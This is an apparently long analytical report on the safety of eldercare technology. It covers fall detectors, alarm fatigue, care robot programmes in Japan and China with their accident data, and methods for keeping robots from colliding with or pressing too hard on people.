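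Low-resolution thermal cameras record warm shapes instead of faces, so they may be more acceptable in private rooms. *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell* (2026) tested a language model on such video. In the laboratory, actors got up within seconds, and the model classified several of their falls as deliberate. In a real home, the camera's view included the floor on only one of eight days, which left nine visible falls, all staged by the research team. The researchers also simulated the low resolution and expect real low-cost sensors to do worse.

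A wearable sensor works in the bathroom without filming anyone, but only while the person wears it. Someone with dementia may take it off or forget to charge it.

### Alarm fatigue and misplaced reliance

People who hear many false alarms tend to respond more slowly or switch the alarms off, which is known as alarm fatigue. A carer who has answered 23 alarms and found each resident safely in bed will probably finish what she is doing before answering the 24th. If that resident has fallen, they wait longer for help, even though the detector is as accurate as before. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues therefore propose judging systems by false alarms per day and staff workload as well as accuracy.

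Freeman, Otalvaro Zapata and Sargent surveyed and interviewed staff at three Canadian care homes that had tried bed sensors (*Enhancing Quality of Resident Care and Staff Efficiency Through Implementation of Sensors*, 2025). Staff liked making fewer routine checks at night, but only 54% of those surveyed trusted the notifications. Overloaded Wi-Fi delayed some alerts, and cleaners dislodged sensors when they moved the beds. If a sensor stops reporting falls, a carer looking at the dashboard may wrongly conclude that no one has fallen.

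Checking on residents less often becomes dangerous if staff rely too much on the sensor. Suppose carers look in every hour, so a resident who falls waits 30 minutes on average and never more than an hour. The home then installs a detector that catches 80% of falls, with help arriving in a minute, and reduces the checks to one every four hours. The average wait drops slightly, to about 25 minutes. But three-quarters of the missed falls, or 15% of all falls, now leave the resident on the floor for more than an hour, which never happened with hourly checks.

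### Hefei and people who live alone

Xinhua's *From smart sensors to AI robots, technology transforming China's elderly care* (2026) describes a government-funded programme in Luyang District of Hefei, in eastern China. The programme has put door sensors, smoke detectors and other devices in the homes of more than 600 older people who live alone, most of them 80 or over. The system sends an alert if a sensor registers no door activity for more than 24 hours or a smoke detector goes off. Family members, community workers and community officials form three tiers of responders. The programme handles about a dozen alerts a day, or roughly one per home every 50 days.

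The door sensor is a backstop because it does not detect falls directly. If a man falls just after coming home at six in the evening, it may not trigger an alert until six the next day. By then he could have been on the floor far longer than the hour that counts as a long lie. The alert could still save his life if nobody else would have come for a week.

Once an alert goes out, his safety depends on who answers. If each tier had a 70% chance of responding within 15 minutes and the tiers were independent, all three would fail to respond in time for 2.7% of alerts, or about one every three days. They aren't fully independent, because the daughter, the community worker and the official may all be asleep at three in the morning or away during a holiday. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, gives no response times, no share of alerts that were real and no count of emergencies that the sensors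 missed. Readers could judge the programme's safety better from these figures than from the number of homes.

Supporters can reasonably reply that an imperfect alarm is better than none for someone who lives alone. Suppose a frail woman falls once a year and wears a detector that catches 80% of falls and raises 0.17 false alarms a week. Her son would get about nine false alarms a year, and only about one alarm in twelve would be real. That would be tiresome, but he could phone her first and send a neighbour if she didn't answer. Without the detector, she might lie on the floor until the next carer's visit. The argument is much weaker if he stops his evening calls because she has the device, since those calls would have caught some of the falls it misses.

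## Nursing homes that use robots in Japan and China

By the government's broad definition of a robot, the most common care robots in Japanese nursing homes are sensors that detect when someone leaves a bed. Japan has subsidised such devices for more than a decade, and China started a national pilot in 2025. Both programmes put machines among ordinary residents and staff for months or years, so in principle they could reveal accidents too rare to show up in a trial with nine volunteers.

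### What the Japanese subsidies paid for

Japan's government began funding the development of care robots for selected tasks in 2013. From 2015, it also gave the 47 prefectures (regional governments) money to improve long-term care, and by 2019, 43 of them were using some of it to help nursing homes buy robots. In 2017, according to *Robots and labor in the service sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026), a prefecture usually paid half the price of each robot, up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000), to the first homes that applied. These terms favoured cheap devices, since a home got back half the price of a 200,000-yen device but only 5% of the price of a 2-million-yen one.

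Officially, a robot is a machine that senses something, makes a decision and acts physically in response. Of the 857 nursing homes in the study, 26% had at least one in 2017. Monitoring systems were the most common, in 14.9% of homes. Transfer aids were in 7.7%, and were more often suits worn by the carer than machines that lift the resident. Bathing aids were in 2.9% of homes, robots for conversation or comfort in 2.8%, and robotic aids for getting around in about 1%.

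Probably few of these devices used a learned policy. A suit that supports the carer's back can follow fixed rules, and so can a mattress sensor that sounds an alarm when it no longer detects weight. Eggleston and colleagues describe the robots of 2017 as inputs for specific tasks. Their results therefore apply only indirectly to robots that learn to dress or lift people.

Japan's more ambitious robots are mostly still in test rooms. News Arena's *Japan's caregiver robots* (2026) describes tests in which engineers cleared the floor, adjusted the lighting and stood ready to step in. In some cases, a person remotely controlled some or all of the robot's actions.

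### Uneven subsidies as a natural experiment

A simple comparison of homes with and without robots could mislead, because the two groups differed in other ways. Homes with robots had 48 care workers on average, compared with 40 in the others, and were more likely to have wheelchair lifts and a personnel manager. If they found it easier to keep staff, good management might be the reason.

Eggleston and colleagues therefore used an instrumental variable, which is something that affects how many homes have robots but doesn't affect staffing in any other way. Their instrument was the number of robots that each prefecture planned to subsidise, which ranged from none to 1.16 per nursing home. In its simplest form, the method calculates

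effect of having robots = (difference in staffing between prefectures) / (difference in the share of homes with robots)

Suppose 20% of homes have robots in prefectures without subsidies, and 40% do in prefectures with generous subsidies. Homes in the subsidised prefectures also have 5.6% more care workers on average. If the subsidies affected staffing only through robots, the extra 20% of homes with robots account for the whole difference, so the effect in those homes is 5.6% / 0.20 = 28%. The real calculation also adjusts for the size of the home, the residents' needs, the local labour market and other factors.

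| Homes with robots, compared with homes without | Adjusted comparison | With the instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Care workers | 4% more | 28% more |
| Nurses | 7% more | 39% more |
| All staff | 6% more | 26% more |
| Care workers in regular jobs | 3% more | 8% fewer (not significant) |
| Care workers on flexible contracts | 8% more | About twice as many |
| Manager calls staff retention a problem | 2 percentage points less often | 26 percentage points less often |

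All the growth was in staff on flexible contracts, many of whom work part-time. Eggleston and colleagues had no data on working hours, so a home that replaced ten full-time carers with twenty half-time ones would appear to have added staff. The estimate for regular care workers is too imprecise to rule this out, since its 95% interval runs from 27% fewer workers to 17% more.

The effects also seem too large. The average home had 42 care workers, so an increase of 28% means about 12 extra care workers in a home whose only robot was often a monitoring system. The table reports differences in logarithms as percentages, which works only for small differences. With an exact conversion, "about twice as many" becomes almost three times as many.

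One possible reason is that the method magnifies small errors. Going from no planned subsidies to the average plan of 0.21 robots per home raised the share of homes with robots by only about 9 percentage points. If the prefectures with subsidies had 1% more care workers for some unrelated reason, dividing that 1% by 0.09 would give an estimated effect of 11%.

Eggleston and colleagues looked for such reasons. They found that prefectures with and without subsidies had similar labour markets, and they took into account whether a prefecture also subsidised recruitment or better facilities. These checks support the direction of the result more than its size. At the least, the study gives little reason to think that early care robots shrank the workforce in these homes.

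The retention result is also uncertain. The 95% interval for the 26-point drop runs from about 2 to 50 points. The measure is the manager's opinion, and actual turnover of care workers did not fall significantly. In an earlier version of the study, *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka (2021) also found that robots lowered the monthly wages of regular nurses. They interpreted this as a sign of lighter work, but a nurse might prefer higher pay to lighter work.

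### Restraints, bedsores and visits to the room

The 2017 survey didn't measure the quality of care, although Eggleston and colleagues take the higher number of nurses as a hint that it may have improved. In *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2025) report more direct evidence from surveys in 2020 and 2022. Homes with robots used restraints less and had fewer pressure ulcers, which are sores from staying in one position for too long.

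Robots could plausibly cause these differences. A transfer aid makes it easier to move someone who can't turn over, and a carer with a bed sensor may feel less need to tie a restless resident down. But this second study doesn't use the subsidies as an instrument, so the differences may arise because well-run homes both buy robots and avoid restraints. Some homes may also have replaced physical restraints with bed alarms, which can keep people in bed too.

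The Robot Report's *Robots in nursing homes can improve patient care, employee retention, finds study* (2025) reports that homes with robots had higher demand for part-time, less experienced staff and lower demand for experienced staff. This could affect safety, because an experienced carer is more likely to notice when a resident is unusually confused and shouldn't use the transfer aid.

Neither study counted injuries involving robots. In a Japanese government survey that Eggleston and colleagues cite, 32% of workers who had used monitoring robots said they visited residents' rooms less often. Fewer visits save work and let residents sleep, but a resident may wait longer for help if the sensor misses a fall.

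### Wright's fieldwork in one nursing home

The anthropologist James Wright watched staff at a publicly funded Japanese nursing home try out three robots. Hug was a lifting machine, like the one that the humanoid RHP Friends pushes. Paro, a robotic baby seal, was meant to comfort residents and encourage them to communicate. Pepper, a humanoid, helped with recreation. The makers intended all three to save staff time, but the home's director concluded that none saved enough.

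*Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?* (Hundt, 2024), a review of Wright's book, says that the robots added to the staff's workload and undermined the most meaningful moments of their jobs, and that the home eventually returned them. Wright, quoted in Asian Robotics Review's *Are Eldercare Robots Ineffective?*, writes that the robots themselves "required care". Staff had to move, clean and start them up, explain them repeatedly to residents, watch them constantly during use and put them away afterwards.

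Suppose a robot leads exercises for half an hour, and a carer spends ten minutes fetching it and setting it up and five minutes putting it away. If the carer also has to stay and watch, the session takes 45 minutes of staff time, which is more than the carer would need to lead the exercises without the robot.

As with the German robot Navel, a record without accidents is weak evidence that the robot would be safe alone with residents, because people watch it constantly.

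### Whether the findings conflict

The two studies mostly concern different devices. In the 2017 survey, well over half of the homes with robots had monitoring systems, about one in nine had a robot for conversation or comfort, and one in eight had a lifting machine like Hug. A sensor under a mattress stays in place, and nobody has to explain it to the residents every day. Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston found that the link between robots and employment was strongest for monitoring robots.

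Some of the findings may agree, since a home might hire more people to handle the extra work that robots create. More staff therefore doesn't necessarily mean that robots made the work easier. The retention result is harder to reconcile with Wright's account, because robots that only added chores would be unlikely to make carers easier to keep.

The survey may also miss failures like the ones Wright saw. It covered only robots in use at the time, so a home that had returned its robots would probably count as having none. It also doesn't distinguish homes that use a robot every day from homes that keep it in a cupboard. Fieldwork can show whether a home's robots go unused, but not how common this is. Monitoring sensors probably help staff somewhat, but it seems unproven that lifting machines and social robots save more work than they create.

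### Accidents and near misses in Japan

In late 2020, Mitsubishi Research Institute sent questionnaires to 1,517 Japanese care facilities with robots, in a project funded by Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare. Of the 639 that replied, 29 reported at least one accident in the past year that involved the use of a care robot and sent someone to a doctor. Eighty-nine facilities reported near misses.

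The 25 facilities that gave a number averaged 2.9 accidents each, or 72 in total, and the other four had at least one each. That makes at least 76 accidents among the 592 facilities that answered the question, or roughly one a year for every eight facilities.

This rate is probably the closest thing to an injury rate for care robots in everyday use, and it is clearly not zero. But it is a rate per facility, and a facility may have one device or fifty. Most facilities contacted didn't reply. The survey also covered monitoring devices, so some of the accidents may have been falls that a sensor missed rather than injuries caused by a machine.

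The survey mentions an old rule of thumb that every serious accident comes with 29 minor ones and 300 near misses, or ten near misses per accident. These facilities reported about five per accident. The rule is crude, but the gap may mean that staff left many near misses unrecorded.

Most facilities were also poorly prepared for accidents. Although most had people in charge of choosing or using robots, 84% had no manual for accidents involving robots or digital devices, and 41% didn't assess the risks before introducing the devices. Only 8% reported near misses to the manufacturers, so a manufacturer could sell a device for years without hearing about most of them.

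An assistive technology association also collects reports for Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare on accidents and near misses with care equipment in general. Between April 2023 and March 2025 it received 456 reports, including 160 about wheelchairs and 40 about monitoring systems for people who wander. In eight cases, a monitoring system failed to detect that someone had left the bed, and the person nearly fell. In six others, staff had forgotten to switch the system on.

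This collection is poorly suited to learning robots. According to the association, テクノエイド協会, it in principle covers only accidents that the product did not cause or whose cause is unknown. It might therefore exclude a harmful movement caused by a robot's faulty learned policy. テクノエイド協会 (2024) explains that facilities don't have to respond if they have nothing to report, and don't have to submit a case identical to one already on the association's website. The same fault in a hundred homes could therefore appear as a single case, and nobody can calculate an accident rate from the collection.

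The focus is on how people use equipment because misuse, carelessness or equipment that didn't suit the person or the surroundings caused about 60% of serious accidents, according to a 2012 report by the association, also funded by Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare. Misuse is harder to distinguish from a defect when a robot runs a learned policy. If a resident with dementia grabs a robot's wrist and the robot pulls her over, she has used it in an unintended way, but a robot for a nursing home should be able to handle that.

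Other authorities record serious product accidents. テクノエイド協会's *厚生労働省、消費者庁、NITEが公開している介護機器に係る事故及びヒヤリハット情報* lists 75 such accidents involving care equipment over the same two years, including 33 deaths. Mobility scooters accounted for 17 of the deaths and electric beds for nine. The summary has no category for robots, though it has one for other equipment. This is only weak evidence that robots are safe, because few robots in Japanese care homes can move a person with any force.

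### The rules of China's national pilot

China's pilot is for robots that do much more. In May 2025, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Civil Affairs invited companies, universities and care providers to apply together. Their notice lists possible uses, including lifting people, turning them in bed, bathing them, feeding them and helping them use the toilet. One proposed robot for people with dementia would change the subject when someone becomes verbally aggressive.

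Each trial must last at least six months, and the whole project must finish within two years of selection. A product for private homes must be tested with at least 200 robots in 200 households, and a product for communities or institutions with at least 20 robots in 20 communities or 20 nursing homes.

Before a trial, the product must pass all compulsory tests, and applicants must consider hazards such as mechanical defects, battery faults and poor interaction between people and robots. During the trial, they must employ safety staff, promptly report the causes of incidents and how they will fix them, and write a report every two months. The ministries can end a project's participation if it has an accident or leaves a serious hazard uncorrected.

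These are sensible conditions, and the trials will be much larger than the two-home test of the feeding robot FEAST. Even so, 200 robots used for half a year give only 100 robot-years of data. If nobody is seriously injured in that time, the rule of three gives an upper 95% bound of 3% per robot per year on the rate of serious injury, or about 30 injuries a year among 1,000 robots. For the minimum trial in nursing homes, the bound would be 30% per robot per year.

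The application form asks for the expected satisfaction of users and for a fault rate, but not for injuries or the number of times a person had to step in. The fault rate is

(number of robots with a fault during the trial) / (number of robots in the trial)

If ten of 200 robots have faults, the fault rate is 5%, whether each one fails once or every day. The formula also does not distinguish harmless failures from harmful ones, and neither does a success rate.

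The rule about ending participation could also discourage companies from reporting accidents, since a company may lose its place in the pilot by reporting one. Ending a trial after a serious injury makes sense, but a company that promptly reports a minor one should have some protection. Otherwise, the ministries may hear mainly about accidents that companies can't hide.

The companies have to keep the two-monthly reports on file for inspection, but the notice doesn't require anyone to publish them. Under the notice, the ministries will present the results on their websites, but as of early December 2026, neither a list of the chosen projects nor any results appear to be public.

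### Forty-three robots in a Beijing care station

A district in the south of Beijing opened a care station with robots in March 2026. The Straits Times' *'You don't feel so alone'*, an article supplied by the Chinese newspaper China Daily, reports that the station has used 43 robots from 24 companies. Officials said they had withdrawn about ten of these for changes after feedback from users. The article doesn't say which ones, or whether any of the feedback concerned safety.

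One of the failures was a life-size humanoid modelled on the poet Su Dongpo, which cost more than 600,000 yuan. It could recite verse and talk about food, but the operator removed it after a few days because almost nobody used it. The operator says that every robot in the building is in use, but this does not count the unpopular ones that have been removed.

Feedback also improved some machines. After an 80-year-old visitor said that stairs were the real problem, the maker of a powered walking suit sped up its work on a stair-climbing mode. Laboratory testing might not have revealed this need. But climbing stairs is more dangerous than walking on flat ground, so features that users ask for can also introduce new hazards.

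The visitors differ from the residents of most nursing homes. One woman had travelled an hour by bus, mainly for the food, and a man in his eighties had tried the massage robot. A representative of the robots' supplier said the machines people ask for most, which involve close physical contact, are not yet widely deployed because the technology isn't safe enough.

The three massage robots do touch people, and clients keep them booked all day. A camera finds the right places on the body, and silicone-tipped arms press on them. Massage is an easier task than dressing or lifting someone, since the person lies still, can ask for less pressure and doesn't depend on the robot for support. One therapist supervises three or four devices, which saves work but means the therapist can't watch every client at once.

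These robots could provide useful evidence about safety. If each of the three gave six massages a day for 100 days, that would be 1,800 sessions. If someone asked the clients about pain or bruises the next day and found no injuries, the upper 95% confidence bound on the injury rate would be about one in 600 sessions. The station presumably has booking records, but it has published neither the number of sessions nor any follow-up.

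### The bed that didn't understand dialect

Qingdao, on China's east coast, has a 9,600-square-metre training centre for care robots. According to Xinhua's *Across China* (2026), 45 companies train 210 products there. Human trainers guide robots through movements such as gripping objects and turning switches, and the centre logs every attempt. One robot folds sweaters thousands of times a day. These recordings have the gap Stefik pointed out, because a sweater on a table doesn't react to the robot as a person might, for example by pulling an arm away.

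The centre also works with nursing homes. In an early trial, a resident muttered in thick dialect that they wanted to lean back for a bit, and the smart bed did nothing. It recognised commands such as "raise the headrest", but not that phrase. Technicians recorded the phrase, and the manufacturer worked with a language-model company to rebuild the part of the software that interprets speech.

Engineers writing a list of commands would probably not have thought of this phrase, and the trial revealed the problem with little harm. The bed failed at its task, but the resident was lying down, so it was safe for the bed to stay still.

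The new software should understand many more phrases, but it may also guess wrong. A bed that moves when the resident meant something else can trap an arm or a leg. In seven of the 20 serious accidents with electric beds in the Japanese records, someone got caught in the bed, and in five, part of the bed suddenly dropped. The improvement could replace a harmless failure with a harmful one. To prevent this, the bed could ask for confirmation, move slowly and stop when it meets resistance.

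Learning from use works best for failures that people notice. When a bed freezes, someone calls a technician. If the software misinterprets a sentence and raises the bed slightly too far, a resident with dementia may not complain, and the mistake may never reach the training data. Serious accidents are too rare for a system to learn much from them.

Frequent updates also weaken the safety record. If a manufacturer in the national pilot updated its 200 robots every month, each version would have only about 17 robot-years of use. Even with no serious injuries, the upper bound on the serious injury rate would be 18% per robot per year for a single version, compared with 3% for the whole trial. Evidence from earlier months is still relevant when an update is small, but replacing the part that interprets speech is a major change.

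### Use and satisfaction without counts of harm

China's state media describe a growing number of robots in care homes. Global Times reported in August 2026 on a nursing home in Shenzhen where robots recite poems, play chess, lead tai chi and deliver supplies. In one scene, a resident in her seventies calls out to a robot that had arrived that morning, and it stands up and walks towards her. The home's vice president praises the robots' companionship, but the article doesn't mention how often the robots fall or how close residents sit to them.

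Officials, operators and manufacturers all have reasons to present the programmes as successes. They do report task failures, such as the frozen bed and the unpopular poet, but these fit easily into a report about progress, and an injury would not. The absence of injuries from these articles is therefore weak evidence that none occurred. Such accidents do happen in China, where humanoids hit people in Chengdu and Xiangyang in 2026.

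There appear to be no published figures on injuries, staff interventions or hours of use for the Beijing station, the Qingdao centre or the national pilot. Japan's 2020 survey counted accidents, but not hours or interventions. Xinhua quotes a gerontologist who expects nursing homes to remain the main setting for care robots for the next two or three years, before the robots gradually enter family homes. Starting in nursing homes makes sense for safety, because a carer is usually nearby when a robot fails. But if nobody records how often carers have to step in, experience there will provide little evidence of what would happen to someone living alone.

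## Predicting people's movements and stopping the robot in time

A robot that works without a carer beside it has to predict what the person will do and change its own movement in time. It may never move if it allows for everything the person might do, but if it relies on a prediction, the person may do something it hasn't allowed for.

### The freezing robot problem

Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, described the "freezing robot" problem, in which a robot is too careful to move through a crowd. Once the surroundings become complicated enough, its planner rates every way forward as unsafe and the robot stands still.

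In a narrow space, one person is enough to leave a robot with no path past them that is certain to be safe. Suppose a robot is carrying towels along a corridor 2 metres wide, and a resident with a walker is in the middle. If she could walk in any direction at 1 metre a second, she could be anywhere across the corridor a second from now.

Predicting each person's movements more accurately doesn't always help. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows that a planner can freeze even if it knows everybody's path in advance. People walking shoulder to shoulder leave no gap, although they would make room for someone coming the other way. A planner that treats their paths as fixed has to go around the group, and in one run a robot hit a wall while trying to get out of the way.

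Trautman's answer was to predict the movements of the people and the robot jointly, so that the forecast includes people making room for the robot. The method was tested in 488 runs in a busy dining hall at the California Institute of Technology. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, the best version of the method did about as well as a person steering the robot. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as that version.

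Counting on people to make way for a robot is riskier in a nursing home than in a cafeteria. A diner with a tray can step aside, but a woman with a walker may need several seconds, and someone with dementia may not understand that the robot needs to pass.

### Worst-case reachability

Reachability analysis calculates from which situations the robot can still avoid a collision. Let *x* describe a situation, including the positions and speeds of the robot and the person, and let *l*(*x*) be the gap between them, which is negative if they collide. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, explain the basic method and mention a version that treats outside influences as an opponent. With the person as the opponent, the value of a situation is roughly

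V(*x*) = max over *u*, min over *d*, of the smallest *l* from now on

where *u* stands for the robot's movements and *d* for the person's. If V(*x*) is zero or more, the robot can avoid a collision whatever the person does. A safeguard can therefore leave the learned policy alone while V is positive and take over when it reaches zero:

action = the policy's choice if V(*x*) > 0; the safest available movement if V(*x*) ≤ 0

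This interferes as little as possible, but it can make the robot jerk back and forth if the policy keeps heading for the limit. A control barrier function avoids that by slowing the robot earlier. It requires that a safety margin *h* never shrink faster than some rate α(*h*), and it changes the policy's action only as much as needed to meet this condition. If α(*h*) is 2*h* per second, a margin of 40 cm may shrink by at most 80 cm a second, and a margin of 10 cm by at most 20 cm a second.

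*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot policies, notes that such a proof covers every movement the mathematical model can produce. But if the model limits a hand to 1 metre a second and a frightened person swings their hand at 3 metres a second, the proof doesn't apply.

The calculation also becomes impossible for complicated robots. The classical method computes V on a grid of situations. With 50 grid points for each quantity, a simple vehicle described by five quantities needs about 312 million points. The lifting robot AIREC has 35 joints, each with a position and a speed, so it would need about 10¹¹⁹ points, even without including the person. Wang and colleagues recommend learning an approximation of the safety function for such systems, but if the approximation is wrong, the proof no longer holds.

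Worst-case analysis also brings back the problem of freezing. *HumanHalo* (2025), which concerns drones flying close to people, describes an "inevitable-collision state", in which by some moment the person could be anywhere the robot can reach, so no movement is guaranteed to be safe. A robot pulling a sleeve up someone's arm is in this state almost from the start, which is why the MIT dressing guarantee allowed gentle contact.

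### Losing confidence in a forecast

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, let the robot use a forecast but distrust it when the person stops behaving as expected. The robot assumes that people usually choose movements that serve a goal, such as walking straight to a chair. If Q(*x*, *u*) measures how well movement *u* serves the goal, the forecast is

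P(*u* | *x*, β) = e^(βQ(*x*, *u*)) / Σ e^(βQ(*x*, *u*′))

where the sum runs over all the movements in the model. The number β is the robot's confidence. If β is high, the forecast is a narrow path to the chair. If it is zero, every movement in the model is equally likely. The robot considers several values of β at once and, after each observed movement, updates how much it believes in each:

new belief in β ∝ P(observed movement | *x*, β) × old belief in β

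Suppose a resident can step forwards or sideways, and Q is 0.5 higher for the forward step. The robot considers only β = 10 and β = 0.05, and gives β = 10 a probability of 90%. It then predicts a sideways step with a probability of about 5.5%. After one sideways step, the probability of β = 10 drops to 11% and that of another sideways step rises to 44%, so the robot gives her much more room.

To test the method, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them while a simulated drone flew through the same space. The planner rejected positions where the chance of a collision exceeded 1%. When people walked around a coffee spill that the drone didn't know about, the adaptive drone almost always kept a safe distance, while drones with a fixed β came closer to people. When people headed for an unknown goal, all the drones kept similar distances, but the adaptive one arrived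 several seconds sooner.

A path that meets the 1% threshold can still have a total collision risk above 1%, because the planner uses the highest collision probability at any single moment as its estimate for the whole path. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is optimistic and rely on constant replanning to make up for it.

The method also assumes that the person doesn't react to the robot, but a care recipient may back away from it or grab it. In the drone example, the modelled person either walks at about 1 metre a second or stands still. Even with no confidence, the forecast spreads only over walking and standing, so it never includes a fall.

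Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) report in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* that earlier versions of this forecasting method needed the robot to move slowly and handled at most two people. Their version, which they suggest could be used in care homes, runs on a graphics processor and updates its forecast for several people 125 times a second. This should help in a crowded day room, but the robot still needs a list of places people might be heading for.

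### An error margin from past data

Conformal prediction adds a margin to any forecast, including one from a neural network that nobody can inspect. Engineers run the forecaster on recordings that it didn't train on and measure how far off it was each time. With *n* recorded errors and a permitted miss rate ε, the margin is the error with rank

⌈(1 − ε)(*n* + 1)⌉

counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 recordings and a 1% miss rate, this is the 990th smallest error. Suppose it is 12 cm. The robot then treats the hand as being anywhere within 12 cm of its predicted position.

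A new position falls inside the margin with probability at least 1 − ε if the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that their order carries no information. The new error is then equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000, so it has a 99% chance of being among the 990 smallest. The guarantee requires no other assumptions about how people move or how the forecaster works.

But the guarantee holds only on average. Suppose the recordings come equally from 20 residents. If the margin always covers 19 of them but misses the hand of a man with spasms in one forecast out of five, the average coverage is still 99%. A new resident who moves differently from the people in the recordings breaks exchangeability. A new medicine, a lower chair, a camera knocked by a cleaner, or a robot that moves faster than the one in the recordings and startles people can also break it.

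*SPARC* (Hossain, Teusch and Müller, 2026) forecasts the motion of the whole body and sets a separate 95% range for each joint at each moment. If 20 such ranges were independent, all of them would contain the true position only 36% of the time. To avoid a person's entire arm for the next second with 95% confidence, a robot needs a wider margin, set for the whole movement.

*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) combines conformal margins with a guaranteed way to stop. Two cameras locate a person's joints, and a neural network predicts where they will go. Before each small movement, the robot checks a plan to make the movement and then brake to a standstill. It makes the movement only if no part of the arm could touch the person before it stops. Otherwise, it follows the last plan that passed the check, so it always has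 a stopping path that was safe according to the forecast.

The margins enclose about 13% of the volume of those based on a standard worst-case speed, which for a sphere means about half the radius. Thumm and colleagues conclude from their tests, with 99.999% confidence, that dangerous failures occur at most 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour, or about once in 120 years of continuous operation. This bound holds only for people who move like those in the test data and spend 2.3 minutes of each hour within the robot's reach. A person being dressed is within reach the whole time. If the failure rate rose in proportion, the bound would be about one dangerous failure every 40,000 hours.

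A separate monitor checks whether the camera images and movements look unfamiliar. If they do, the system temporarily uses its own earlier predictions instead, which reduced interruptions by 24% in a real workspace. This is a sensible way to handle a bad image in a factory. In care, however, the movement may look unfamiliar because the person is collapsing, and the robot would then briefly rely on a forecast made before the collapse.

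### How far away the robot must stay

These methods all have to turn a forecast into a distance. Suppose a robot arm moves towards a person at speed *v*_R, takes a time *t*_r to react and then brakes evenly for a time *t*_b. Meanwhile the person's hand moves towards the robot at speed *v*_H. To stop before they touch, the robot must keep a distance of

*D* = *v*_H(*t*_r + *t*_b) + *v*_R*t*_r + ½*v*_R*t*_b + *m*

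where *m* allows for measurement error. Thumm and colleagues give 2.0 metres a second as the human speed that an international standard assumes. With a robot moving at 0.5 metres a second, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, a braking time of 0.2 seconds and a 10 cm allowance, the distance in metres is

*D* = 2.0 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 + ½ × 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.80

| Change to the example | Distance |
|---|---|
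| None | 80 cm |
| Robot at half speed, braking equally hard | 54 cm |
| Reaction takes 0.5 seconds | 180 cm |
| Hand moves at 0.5 metres a second | 35 cm |
| Forecast keeps a resting hand within 12 cm of its position | 32 cm |

The person's movement accounts for 60 of the 80 cm, so slowing the robot helps mainly because it then stops sooner. Predicting the person's movement helps more, but only if the prediction is accurate for that person.

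Even a distance rule of 32 cm would prevent a robot from giving care that involves touch. In the MIT dressing test, the gripper worked within 8 or 9 cm of the arm, and a feeding robot has to bring a fork to the person's mouth. The rule can still protect other people, such as a visitor who walks up behind the robot while it is dressing someone.

### Limiting force during contact

When a task involves contact, the robot has to limit how hard it pushes and pulls. The simplest safeguard is to pause when the force reaches a threshold, such as 35 newtons (N) for the Sheffield dressing robot or 1 N for the Washington feeding robot near the mouth. But the robot pauses only after the force has built up, and a stiff arm can build up a lot of force in a few centimetres of movement.

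Compliant control makes the arm give way from the start. In Lu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *GentleHumanoid*, a humanoid's shoulders, elbows and hands follow their intended movements as if springs pulled them along:

*f* = *K*_p(*x*_target − *x*) + *K*_d(*v*_target − *v*)

The first term grows with the distance from the target position, and the second damps the movement so that the arm doesn't bounce. If something blocks the arm, the distance grows and the spring pulls harder, so a second formula caps the force at a limit τ:

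*f*_limited = min(1, τ/‖*f*‖) × *f*

Suppose the spring has a stiffness of 100 N per metre and the person holds the robot's hand 30 cm from its target. The spring would pull with 30 N, but if the limit is 10 N, the formula reduces the pull to a third. The operator can set the limit from 5 to 15 N, depending on the task.

Lu and colleagues trained the policy by reinforcement learning to move as these formulas prescribe while simulated people pushed and pulled on the robot. They chose the directions of these forces from recorded human postures, so that a pull on the hand also moved the elbow and shoulder naturally. They tested the policy on a real Unitree G1, a small humanoid. A person pulled the robot's wrist with a force gauge, and the arm gave way at around the chosen limit in different postures. With two policies that lacked this training, moving the arm took peak forces of 25 and 51 N.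 The robot also hugged a mannequin fitted with pressure sensors. With the new policy, the force stayed bounded even when the mannequin stood in the wrong place, whereas the other policies pressed harder or failed to complete the hug.

This is good evidence that a robot can learn to yield, but the force limit isn't guaranteed to hold. It caps a force in the formula that the policy learned to imitate, not the current in the motors. During training, the penalty for excessive force began only 10 N above the limit, and the real robot sometimes exceeded its limit by 1 to 3 N. The test also used a mannequin, which doesn't twist or push back as a person might.

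A force limit doesn't determine the pressure on the skin either. By Lu and colleagues' figures, 15 N spread over 16 square centimetres presses harder than a child's soft hug but only about half as hard as a strong one. On a quarter of a square centimetre, the same force produces 64 times the pressure. The policy works from joint movements and has no touch sensors, so it can't tell a palm on the back from a fingertip between two ribs. Lu and colleagues suggest adding touch sensing to regulate force more precisely. Sensors over the arms and chest could also detect where the robot is pressing and whether the person has started to slip.

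### Safety filters that learn from images

Many dangers in care are hard to express as a distance or a force, such as a cup about to tip or a thumb bent back in a sleeve. A learned safety filter can estimate the danger of each action from experience instead. One method that Wang and colleagues describe scores an action *u* in situation *x* by

Q(*x*, *u*) = min{*l*(*x*), max over *u*′ of Q(*x*′, *u*′)}

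where *x*′ is the situation that follows. The score is the worst moment that the action leads to, assuming the robot does its best afterwards. If it is negative, the filter blocks the action and substitutes a safer one. With a camera, *x* can be a neural network's summary of the image, and *l* can come from examples that people have labelled as safe or dangerous.

The filter can't detect a danger that the image doesn't show. If cloth covers a thumb, the image may be identical whether the thumb is straight or bent. The filter's training also has to include dangerous situations, which engineers can stage more easily with a cup than with a frail person.

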